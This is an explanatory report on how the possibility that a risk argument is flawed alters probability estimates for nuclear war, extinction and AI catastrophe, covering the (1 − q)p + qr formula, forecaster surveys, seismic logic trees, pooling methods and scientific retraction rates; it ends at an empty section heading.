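# How the chance that a risk argument is flawed changes estimates of catastrophe from AI and nuclear war

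## What does a probability that rests on an argument tell us?

If scientists report that a possible catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, it is naive for a reader to give it that same probability, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The scientists can make mistakes, and among a billion arguments that all look watertight, many would have a hidden flaw. The same problem affects most estimates of the chance of human extinction, a large nuclear war or a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), because these estimates rest on arguments of some kind. Humanity has never gone extinct, for example, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases.

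A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Suppose a traveller has a 95 percent chance of catching her connecting flight if her first flight lands on time, and a 20 percent chance if it lands late. To work out her overall chance of catching the connection, she also needs to know how often the first flight is late. If it is late one time in five, her overall chance is 80 percent.

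The one-in-a-billion figure is also conditional. It is the chance of catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. The scientists can guard against an error in one step by giving a second argument for that step, but they cannot remove the condition, because any further argument they gave to cover the possibility that the whole argument is wrong could also be wrong. A claim that the catastrophe is impossible is conditional too. Ord and colleagues read such a claim as a probability of zero if present beliefs are correct, so the true probability can still be above zero.

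The probability that a reader should assign to a catastrophe depends on three numbers. The stated probability, p, is the figure that the argument gives. The chance of a flaw, q, is the probability that the argument is unsound in a way that matters to that figure. The probability if the argument fails, r, is how likely the catastrophe is, by any route, if the argument is unsound. The overall probability is a weighted average of p and r, in which r has weight q and p has weight 1 − q.

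People tend to overlook r, the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. It is not 100 percent, since a faulty proof that a bridge is safe does not prove that the bridge will fall. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) uses a courtroom example to show why r is hard to find. A witness who is 80 percent reliable confidently accuses a man of murder. In the other 20 percent of cases her testimony carries no information, and the man may still be guilty. The probability of guilt is therefore higher than 80 percent, but we can't work out how much higher from her testimony.

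Lohn treats expert figures on AI the same way. If an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and an analyst considers the expert 30 percent reliable, the analyst can assign 6 percent to catastrophe, 24 percent to no catastrophe and 70 percent to ignorance. Lohn prefers to leave that 70 percent unassigned. Anyone who wants an overall probability has to divide it between catastrophe and no catastrophe, and the result can be anywhere from 6 to 76 percent depending on the split.

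### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) illustrates the distinction with an election in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines that a model built by the polling website FiveThirtyEight gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and that the reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident than that, because political scientists sometimes misunderstand what they are modelling, programmers leave bugs, and staff may publish the two candidates' chances the wrong way round. Each of these happens more often than once in a billion times. He calls the model's figure the internal level of confidence (the stated probability, in the terms above) and the reader's own figure the external level (the overall probability). Almost all the doubt about the incumbent's victory comes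 from the possibility that the model is broken, rather than from the one-in-a-billion upset that the model allows for.

Alexander argues that a flaw in the model should move our estimate of the incumbent's chances toward 50 percent. A reader with no information would start at 50 percent, and weak information would move her less far from there than strong information. This is his answer to the objection that a broken model might just as well have understated the incumbent's chances. He checks it with a case in which the only source for the billion-to-one figure is an insane person who has hallucinated an angel. Nobody would accept the figure on the ground that it is as likely to be too low as too high. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about catastrophes. If p is extremely small, practically any value of r is larger, so doubt about the argument raises the overall probability. If p is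 extremely high, the same doubt lowers it.

The reasoning does not apply to every tiny probability. If Bob holds one of a billion lottery tickets, Alexander accepts that Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery may be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it was fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so r equals p and the chance of a flaw makes no difference. Readers should worry when an argument has moved them far from what they would otherwise have believed.

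Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist argument that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance are 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and that these are therefore the odds that God made it. He accepts that the arithmetic is probably right. The mistake is to treat the probability under one model of how cells arose, in which all the proteins come together at random, as the probability that life arose without a creator. He also says that someone who gives an argument a 99 percent chance of being sound can let it lower a probability by a factor of at most about a hundred, even if the argument itself implies a reduction by a factor of 10 to the power of 20.

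*In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related distinction between a person's credence "by my lights" and their credence "all things considered". The second adjusts the first for the views of other people who are equally well placed to judge. This adjustment could move a figure from 80 to 60 percent even if nobody had found or suspected a particular error.

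Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had written their paper two years before Alexander's post, and the *Journal of Risk Research* published it in March 2010. They gave a formula for the overall probability and divided the possible failures into errors of theory (the background science), model (the picture of the particular case) and calculation (the arithmetic or code). They then applied the formula and these categories to the safety reports for particle accelerators.

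### Frequencies and arguments

Some probabilities depend much less on an argument. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a car insurer, who predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The choice of past data might change the estimate by about 20 percent, which is accurate enough for the insurer's business. A frequency-based estimate like this one comes mainly from how often similar events have happened, while an argument-based estimate comes mainly from reasoning about how the event would happen.

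Most real figures mix the two. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts but none large enough to threaten civilisation, so they estimate the frequency of large impacts with a model of how frequency falls with energy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimate because an asteroid is a purely physical system. It is harder to make such an estimate for wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) uses a model in which wars between states break out at a constant rate. The model gives a 43 percent probability, give or take 1 point, of at least one war in a hundred years with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The historical record does not contradict the assumption of a constant rate, because most of the model's simulated histories contain a peace at least as long as the one after 1945. But the margin of 1 point assumes that the model is right,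 so it does not include the chance that nuclear weapons, or anything else, have changed the rate.

Even counting past catastrophes requires judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting political events, forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes their disagreement over how often nuclear catastrophes had happened. Most said never, because too few people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki to meet the tournament's definition. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years, and some excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which returned the count to zero. Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of years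 without the event to get an upper limit on the yearly rate. For 77 years the limit is about 4 percent a year, which is compatible with almost any view of the danger. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. One common method for estimating the probability of an event without precedent is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Martin Hellman, for instance, estimated the risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by breaking the path to war into four events. The probabilities may come from history, but the choice of steps rests on an argument. Beard and colleagues also describe two estimates of the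 risk that laboratory work on influenza will start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

Estimates of the risk from AI have very little data on past events to draw on. Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning no set of past events similar enough to supply a rate. In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas Groff tried several reference classes and obtained starting probabilities between 5 and 60 percent that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come to control the resources humans now control. He describes the exercise as rough and dependent on subjective judgement.

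A forecaster's opinion may already allow for error. If she considered how her reasoning could be wrong before giving her number, a reader who discounts it for the same doubts counts them twice. A written model's output includes no such allowance unless somebody adds one. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong (q), or the risk in that case (r), so anyone who makes the allowance is guessing. They are right that q and r are guesses, but the unadjusted figure (p) is no safer, because using it means guessing that q is zero.

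### Which event, and by when

Baum (2020) points out in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe it has to be to count. Forecasts of "nuclear war" often don't make the severity clear. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when fear of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine was high, and gives their range as 1.6 to 17 percent. Two of them came from the same group of forecasters, Samotsvety, on the same day. The group put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months at 16 percent, and the chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine in that time at 1.6 percent. These estimates differ tenfold because they are for different events, not because forecasters disagreed. Researchers for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear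 Escalation Risks* (2025) likewise asked separately about nuclear use and the escalation that might follow it.

This report distinguishes four events. A nuclear detonation in war is the hostile use of at least one nuclear weapon. A large nuclear war kills at least ten million people. *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, Open Nuclear Network's survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, uses this threshold. Extinction is the death of all humans, though the 2022 tournament also counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, for example through loss of control to machines.

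Labels don't reliably show which of these a forecaster means. Open Nuclear Network calls ten million deaths a "nuclear catastrophe", while the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which reports the same medians, calls that toll a large-scale nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, an event counted as a nuclear catastrophe only if it killed more than 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people.

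| Event, as the forecasters defined it | By the end of | Superforecasters (median) | Nuclear experts (median) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 2045 | 1% | 5% | Open Nuclear Network |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 4% | 8% | Forecasting Research Institute |
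| Nuclear weapons cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The superforecasters thought extinction about 54 times less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, and the experts about 15 times less likely. The medians are rough, since only four nuclear experts answered the question on a single use of a nuclear weapon, which also covered use by terrorists. The two surveys also fit together poorly. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 at 1.8 percent, while those in the later survey put the chance of the far smaller disaster by 2045 at only 1 percent.

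For AI, the most important distinction is between extinction and existential catastrophe. Freitas Groff expects the degree of AGI control to far exceed the odds of extinction, and places existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, between them. One writer's figure for existential catastrophe can therefore be much higher than another's for extinction even if they agree on how many people will die. Writers easily mix up the two. Lohn, for example, cites the same 25 percent estimate, from a group of people concerned about AI, once as a chance of existential catastrophe and once as a chance of extinction.

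Time spans cause similar confusion. A constant risk of 1 percent a year amounts to 63 percent over a century, and the 43 percent for a war on the scale of the Second World War is only about 0.6 percent a year. In the list from 2022, a prediction market's 11 percent for a hostile detonation is lower than Samotsvety's 16 percent, but it covered only two months. At the same rate, the chance over a full year would be about 50 percent.

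The chance of a flaw does not build up over the years in this way. If an argument for a yearly risk of 1 percent is wrong, it is wrong for all hundred years. A reader should therefore express p and r over the same time span before weighting them by q.

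## How does the chance of a flaw change the number?

The formula for the overall probability follows from the law of total probability. If exactly one of several situations must hold, you can find the probability of an event by multiplying the probability of each situation by the probability of the event in that situation, then adding the results. The traveller's 80 percent chance of catching her connection came from this rule, where the two situations were an on-time first flight and a late one.

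For a risk argument, the two situations are that the argument is sound (A) and that it is unsound (not-A). If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X|A) + P(not-A) × P(X|not-A).

In the terms introduced above, P(not-A) is q, P(A) is 1 − q, P(X|A) is p and P(X|not-A) is r, so

P(X) = (1 − q)p + qr.

The product qr, called the flaw term, is the chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens. The argument's own figure does not include this part of the overall probability.

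Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they set q, the chance that it is unsound, at one in a thousand. They also think the catastrophe is highly unlikely even if the argument is unsound, so they set r, the probability of catastrophe in that case, at one in a thousand. The flaw term, q times r, is then one in a million, and the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

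To see where the increase comes from, imagine a billion such reports, each about a different danger. A million of them are flawed, and catastrophe follows in a thousand of those cases. The other 999 million are sound, and catastrophe follows in about one case. If one of these catastrophes happened, we could be 99.9 percent sure that the report about it was flawed.

Suppose the scientists refine their work and lower the stated probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion. The overall probability falls by only about a tenth of one percent, because the flaw term has not changed. If they instead checked the argument well enough to halve q, the overall probability would halve too.

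The increase from one in a billion to one in a million is still tiny in absolute terms. Ord and colleagues say it matters only when the stakes are very high, and that nobody needs this analysis for an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire. But if the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from one to about a thousand.

### Every figure moves toward r

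The same formula can take another form:

P(X) = r + (1 − q)(p − r).

Multiplying p − r by 1 − q shrinks the distance between the stated probability p and r. If q is 0.1, the overall probability is nine tenths as far from r as p is. The overall probability is lower than p when p is above r, higher when p is below r, and the same when p equals r, as with Bob's lottery ticket. It is p if q is zero, and r if q is 1, which means the argument is certainly unsound.

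This movement is compression. In Alexander's election example, it led toward 50 percent, but for a catastrophe r may be much lower, and finding it is a separate problem.

Allowing for flaws can almost erase the difference between two low estimates. Suppose one argument puts a danger at one in a million and another puts it at one in a billion, and a reader gives both a q of 0.1 and an r of 0.01. The overall probabilities are then 0.10009 percent and 0.1000001 percent, which differ by less than a tenth of one percent of their value even though the original estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. The reader would learn more by finding out which argument was more likely to have a flaw.

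### The floor and the ceiling

The stated probability, p, must be between 0 and 1, so q and r limit the overall probability. Its minimum is qr, when p is 0, and its maximum is 1 − q(1 − r), when p is 1. If q is 0.1 and r is 0.01, the minimum is 0.1 percent and the maximum is 90.1 percent. A reader who accepts those values of q and r cannot consistently give the catastrophe an overall probability outside that range, whatever the value of p.

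These limits are useful for testing claims. If a scientist says that the overall probability of an accident is below one in a million, then qr must be below one in a million. If she accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that her argument is flawed, she must hold that r is below one in a thousand. Similarly, someone who puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 99 percent and r at 1 percent can allow only about a 1 percent chance that his argument is flawed. If he puts r at 50 percent, he can allow a 2 percent chance.

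The overall probability of catastrophe is (1 − q)p + qr, where q is the chance that the argument is flawed, p is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and r is the probability if it is flawed. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall probability could be anything from (1 − q)p to (1 − q)p + q. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.7, these limits give Lohn's range of 6 to 76 percent.

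The floor also shows when a low figure stops mattering much. The flaw term accounts for more than half of the overall probability if

qr > (1 − q)p,

or, equivalently, if p is below qr/(1 − q). With q at 0.1 and r at 0.01, this threshold is about 0.11 percent, or one in 900. An argument that gives exactly that figure leaves the reader with an overall probability of 0.2 percent, half of it from the flaw term. Below the threshold, even an argument that lowered p to zero with the same chance of a flaw would not halve the overall probability. In the example from Ord and colleagues, the threshold is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

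### Low figures and high figures

The table applies the formula to five stated probabilities, with q at 0.1 and r at 0.01 throughout. These values are only for illustration.

| Stated probability | Overall probability | Change in percentage points | Overall divided by stated | Chance of no catastrophe, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | +0.1 | 1,000,000 | 99.9999999% → 99.9% |
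| 1% | 1% | 0 | 1 | 99% → 99% |
| 50% | 45.1% | −4.9 | 0.90 | 50% → 54.9% |
| 99% | 89.2% | −9.8 | 0.90 | 1% → 10.8% |
| 99.9999% | 90.1% | −9.9 | 0.90 | 0.0001% → 9.9% |

Each figure moves a tenth of the way to r, which is 1 percent. One in a billion is about one percentage point below r, so it rises by about a tenth of a point, which is the largest change in ratio. A figure of 99.9999 percent is almost 99 points above r, so it falls by almost ten points, the largest change in percentage points.

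The ratio of the overall probability to the stated one is (1 − q) + qr/p. This ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero, which is why a stated probability of one in a billion becomes a million times larger. Because the ratio never falls below 1 − q, however large p is, a 10 percent chance of a flaw can lower a stated probability by at most a tenth of its value.

High estimates change by equally large ratios if we measure the chance that the catastrophe does not happen. The same formula gives this chance, with 1 − p in place of p and 1 − r in place of r. In the last row of the table, it rises from one in a million to 9.9 percent, which is about 99,000 times as high. High estimates move further in percentage points only because r is low here. If r were 50 percent, an estimate of one in a billion would rise by about five percentage points, and an estimate of 99.9999 percent would fall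 by about five.

When doubt about an argument lowers its estimate of catastrophe from 99 to 89 percent, the catastrophe has not become any harder to bring about, and checking the argument could move the estimate back up. The essay *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* uses a similar example, in which two satellites appear to be on a collision course. As the tracking data get worse, the calculated probability of a collision eventually falls, although bad data do not make satellites any safer. One of several readers who objected to the essay replied that the low probability is correct for someone who knows nothing about the two satellites, because most pairs never collide. Even so, an engineer whose figure is low only because the data are poor has a reason to get better data.

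Ord and colleagues say that their analysis makes little difference to moderately high probabilities. In their illustration, the chance of an error might raise 10 percent to 10.001 percent, which hardly matters, or 0.001 percent to 0.002 percent, which doubles the risk. Both examples add a flaw term of 0.001 percentage points to the stated probability, p. They don't multiply p by 1 − q, but doing so would make almost no difference when q, the chance of a flaw, is very small.

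Suppose q is one in a thousand and r is 1 percent, which gives the same flaw term of 0.001 percentage points. Because r is below 10 percent, the full formula lowers a 10 percent estimate, but only to 9.991 percent. If q is 0.3 and r is still 1 percent, the estimate falls to 7.3 percent, and if q is 0.5 it falls to 5.5 percent. The adjustment can't move any estimate by more than q, so a 10 percent estimate barely changes if its argument is very reliable. Estimates that rest on a long chain of judgments about politics or future technology can change much more.

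### Several models in place of one argument

Calling an argument "sound" or "unsound" is a simplification, since few models are exactly right. Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory or model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating electron orbitals. Analysts often have several models that might be adequate but give different probabilities.

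Earthquake engineers deal with this by using a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is one way to model the danger. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti 2023) describes how they build one. Many earthquake models assume the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the number of earthquakes falls at a steady rate as magnitude rises. Some studies found that the law does not always hold near faults, so the tree may also include a model based on the faults. Analysts weight the models by credibility, for example at 0.6 and 0.4, and then divide each model's weight among the possible values of its uncertain parameters. If half of the 0.6 goes to one value, that branch has a weight of 0.3.

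The law of total probability then gives the overall probability as a weighted arithmetic mean:

P(X) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the probability from one branch, each w is the weight of that branch, and the weights add up to 1. The formula with q and r is the case with two branches. One branch is the argument, with weight 1 − q and figure p. The other is the possibility that the argument is unsound, with weight q and figure r.

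A reader might divide their confidence among three models of a catastrophe: 60 percent to one that puts the risk at one in a million, 30 percent to one that puts it at 0.1 percent, and 10 percent to one that puts it at 10 percent. The overall probability is then 1.03 percent. The high-risk model accounts for 97 percent of this total despite having a tenth of the weight, while the model the reader finds most credible adds almost nothing.

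The same thing happens in practice. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which show the results of a large seismic model, come with a warning that outlier branches can dominate the average. An engineer could avoid this by using the median instead. In the three-model example, the median is one in a million, because the model that gives that figure has more than half the weight. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, the median implies a thousand expected deaths and the mean about ten million. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* recommends the mean whenever a decision needs a single figure, partly because it fits with cost-benefit analysis. Zanetti reports that nearly all engineers use the mean.

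The weights must cover every possibility, including that none of the models is adequate. An analyst who divides all the weight among three models assumes that one of them is adequate, which sets q to zero for the tree as a whole. She can avoid this by adding a "none of these" branch with its own weight and its own r.

Weights are also harder to interpret if every model is partly wrong. In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) responds to critics who say that the axioms of probability rule out treating the weights as probabilities. He thinks the axioms are an obstacle only for someone who believes a branch represents a model as true. On the usual interpretation, which Zanetti describes, a weight is an expert's degree of belief that a model is the one to use.

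Zanetti objects to precise weights. Data on rare earthquakes often cover only a few centuries, and someone who cannot give a precise probability for an event has no better basis for giving a precise probability that a model is correct. Experts often give only verbal judgments, and turning these into numbers involves choices that can raise or lower the estimate. Zanetti would rather report a range of probabilities along with the experts' confidence in it. Averaging still works with a range of weights. If the high-risk model gives a probability of 10 percent and its weight is between 5 and 20 percent, it contributes between 0.5 and 2 percentage points to the average, and the reader can report both ends.

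### Arithmetic and geometric means

Forecasters also often combine probabilities by taking their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that the results don't always add up to 100 percent. If two models give a catastrophe 10 and 40 percent, the geometric mean is 20 percent. The geometric mean of their figures for no catastrophe, 90 and 60 percent, is 73.5 percent, so the two results add up to only 93.5 percent. Forecasters correct this by scaling the results up to 100 percent, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p). This method is called geometric or logarithmic pooling, and taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is called linear pooling.

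Logarithmic pooling and the arithmetic mean differ most when the probabilities are far apart. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1 percent and another who gives 50 percent. Logarithmic pooling produces about 3 percent, and the arithmetic mean is about 25 percent.

The geometric mean of the odds for the three models above, with the same weights, is 0.0025 percent, about 400 times lower than the arithmetic mean. The high-risk model barely affects it. If that model gave 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the arithmetic mean would fall from 1.03 to 0.04 percent, but the geometric mean only from 0.0025 to 0.0016 percent. If instead the most credible model gave one in a trillion rather than one in a million, the geometric mean would fall to about six in a billion, and the arithmetic mean would stay at 1.03 percent.

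The geometric mean is zero if any model with some weight gives a probability of zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. The effect is unacceptable for risk arguments, because one claim that the catastrophe is impossible would cancel every other model, even if the reader thought the argument behind that claim had only a 1 percent chance of being sound.

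The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of the models is the right one to use and we don't know which. Suppose a shop buys equal numbers of unlabelled eggs from two farms. At one farm one egg in ten is bad, and at the other one in ten thousand. About 5 percent of the shop's eggs are bad, as the arithmetic mean predicts. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.33 percent, about a fifteenth of the true rate.

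Ord and colleagues use an arithmetic mean to account for the possibility that their own paper might be wrong. They make the very pessimistic assumption that there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 percent chance that one in a million is the better estimate. The weighted mean is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's estimate. A geometric mean with the same weights would be about two in a billion, which would remove most of the correction.

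The case for geometric means is stronger when the probabilities come from people who have seen different evidence. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, one person sees that the first of two coin tosses landed heads, and another sees that the second landed tails. Together they know that the sequence was heads then tails, and the geometric mean of their probabilities gives that sequence 100 percent. The arithmetic mean gives it only a third, and gives a third to each of two sequences that one of them has ruled out. The geometric mean gives zero to any sequence that either person has ruled out, which is right here because each zero comes from seeing the coin rather than from an argument that might be flawed.

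For this kind of reason, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling can represent a group's opinions fairly but is not the best way to use the group's evidence. They favour geometric pooling when people interpret the same information differently, and multiplying the probabilities when people have separate private information, since two independent reasons to expect something are stronger than one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* also cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real forecasts. These results are about combining people's judgments, so they do not show that a geometric mean is right for rival models of which only one is adequate.

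The arithmetic mean can be badly wrong if the weights are wrong. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in favour of arithmetic means, gave a counterexample. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. We know how lotteries work, so the tenth person should get less weight than each of the others. Another reader replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, and nine of them calculate a tiny figure from the sequence's length. The tenth looks up the sequence and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates could be identical in the two cases, so we can't choose the weights from the numbers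 alone.

The arithmetic mean also has the advantage that the pooled probabilities of mutually exclusive events still add up correctly. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the others. Pooling with the geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5 percent, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5 percent. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. The advantage of geometric pooling is that the result is the same whether the experts update on new evidence before pooling or we update the pooled probabilities afterwards. The arithmetic mean with fixed weights does not have this property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have both advantages.

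An arithmetic mean of rival models handles new evidence correctly as long as the weights are also updated. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent under one model and 0.1 percent under another, and a reader gives them equal weight. The overall risk for the first year is 5.05 percent. Ten years without the catastrophe would have a 35 percent chance under the high-risk model and a 99 percent chance under the low-risk model. If those ten years pass safely, the weight of the high-risk model therefore falls from 50 to 26 percent, and the overall risk for the next year falls to 2.7 percent.

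## How often are careful risk arguments flawed?

The formula for the overall probability requires a value for q, the chance that the argument is flawed. Nobody can measure q for an argument about extinction, but we can look at how arguments go wrong, and at how often scientists, engineers and hospital staff make mistakes in work that other people can check.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually divide their doubts into parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. An astronomer estimating the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth may be unsure of its speed, which is a parameter, or of whether her model can ignore the pull of the other planets. Ord and colleagues consider this division too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the arithmetic and errors in the physics behind the model. They instead divide an argument into theory, model and calculations.

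For the asteroid, the theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model applies that theory to one asteroid, using its observed position, velocity and mass, and includes choices such as whether to ignore its inner structure. The calculations then derive a probability from the model. In less mathematical work, the theory may be an assumption that a field shares. For example, the efficient market hypothesis underlies the Black–Scholes model in economics.

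A theory or model only has to be adequate for the question at hand, not exactly true. A climate model that predicts global temperature well but local temperature badly is adequate for some questions, but not for working out how people in a particular region will live. The same model can therefore have a low q for one purpose and a high q for another. *(Errors in statistical tests)^3* (Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2008) likewise describes models as good enough or not, and adds that the line between the two is partly subjective.

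An argument is sound if its theory is adequate (T), its model is adequate (M) and its calculations are correct (C). Ord and colleagues write the probability of this as

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The model's probability is conditional on the theory because a model based on an inadequate theory will probably be inadequate too. The calculations have a separate probability because people can calculate correctly from a bad model. Suppose the probabilities are 99.9 percent for the theory, 99 percent for the model and 98 percent for the calculations. Their product is 96.9 percent, so q is 3.1 percent. Being certain of the theory would lower q by only a tenth of a percentage point, while being certain of the calculations would lower it by about two points.

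### Kelvin, Castle Bravo and a lost spacecraft

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times the top of his range. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of theory. Leaving out radioactivity today would be a failure of the model, because the theory now includes it.

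In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The test was an experiment in a hard science, and the designers knew that the stakes were high.

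Kelvin and the bomb's designers each gave a range that did not contain the true value. Such a range can allow for doubt about the quantities in a model, but not for a source of heat or a nuclear reaction that the model omits. Even if the designers had tried the most cautious value for every quantity they included, they would not have discovered what lithium-7 would do. For this reason, Ord and colleagues say that conservative assumptions are not enough to make an estimate safe.

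Calculation errors include mistakes in software as well as in arithmetic. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units, while the NASA software that worked with it used metric ones. Mistakes like this are easier to make when different groups carry out different parts of a calculation. Software errors can also stay hidden for years. A bug in a standard search routine for the Java language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very large lists. A program that estimates the risk of a rare catastrophe may also have to work with values far outside the range anyone has tested.

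These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. People remember them because they were dramatic, and nobody has counted the bomb tests and age estimates that used adequate models. To estimate the failure rate, we need samples that researchers did not choose because they contained errors.

### Retracted papers

In *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) counted 596 retractions (withdrawals after publication) among the 9,398,715 articles in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, that were published between 1950 and 2004, or 6.3 per 100,000. Using a statistical model, they estimated that if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, journals would have retracted over 10,000 articles on optimistic assumptions and over 100,000 on pessimistic ones, or about 0.1 to 1 percent of the total. Ord and colleagues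 concluded that the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in their own example was "rather optimistic".

They also believed that most retractions were due to honest mistakes. An earlier study, *Retractions in the research literature*, had attributed only 27.1 percent of 395 retractions from 1982 to 2002 to misconduct. But Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, later reviewed all 2,047 articles that the PubMed database listed as retracted in May 2012, and attributed 67.4 percent to misconduct and only 21.3 percent to error. The difference arose partly because they read investigators' reports as well as the journals' retraction notices, which the papers' own authors often write. One notice mentioned flaws in an experiment's method and analysis, but a Harvard University investigation had found many instances of fabricated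 data.

If only a fifth of the retractions in the model of Cokol and colleagues were for error, the rate for honest error would be about 0.02 to 0.2 percent. An estimate of one in a thousand would then be ordinary rather than optimistic. But fraud, which Ord and colleagues set aside, also affects whether a result is reliable. Fraud and suspected fraud made up 43.4 percent of the retractions that Fang and colleagues reviewed. The rest of the misconduct was plagiarism and duplicate publication, which do not make a finding false. Fraud and error together would account for about two thirds of the modelled rate.

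The number of retractions also depends on how hard people look for bad papers. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, journals retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023, twice as many as in 2020, and the publisher Hindawi alone retracted over 8,000. Research probably did not become twice as unreliable in three years. Many doubtful papers also remain in print. A study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on scientific papers, found that only 21.5 percent had received a correction. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* points out that researchers who find an honest mistake in their own work may be reluctant to retract it because the public associates retraction with fraud.

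Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only if someone notices a serious flaw. This is reasonable for the raw rate of 6.3 in 100,000, except that it includes plagiarised and duplicate papers. The figures of 0.1 and 1 percent are less secure because they come from a model that could be inadequate.

### Dose errors and wrong statistics

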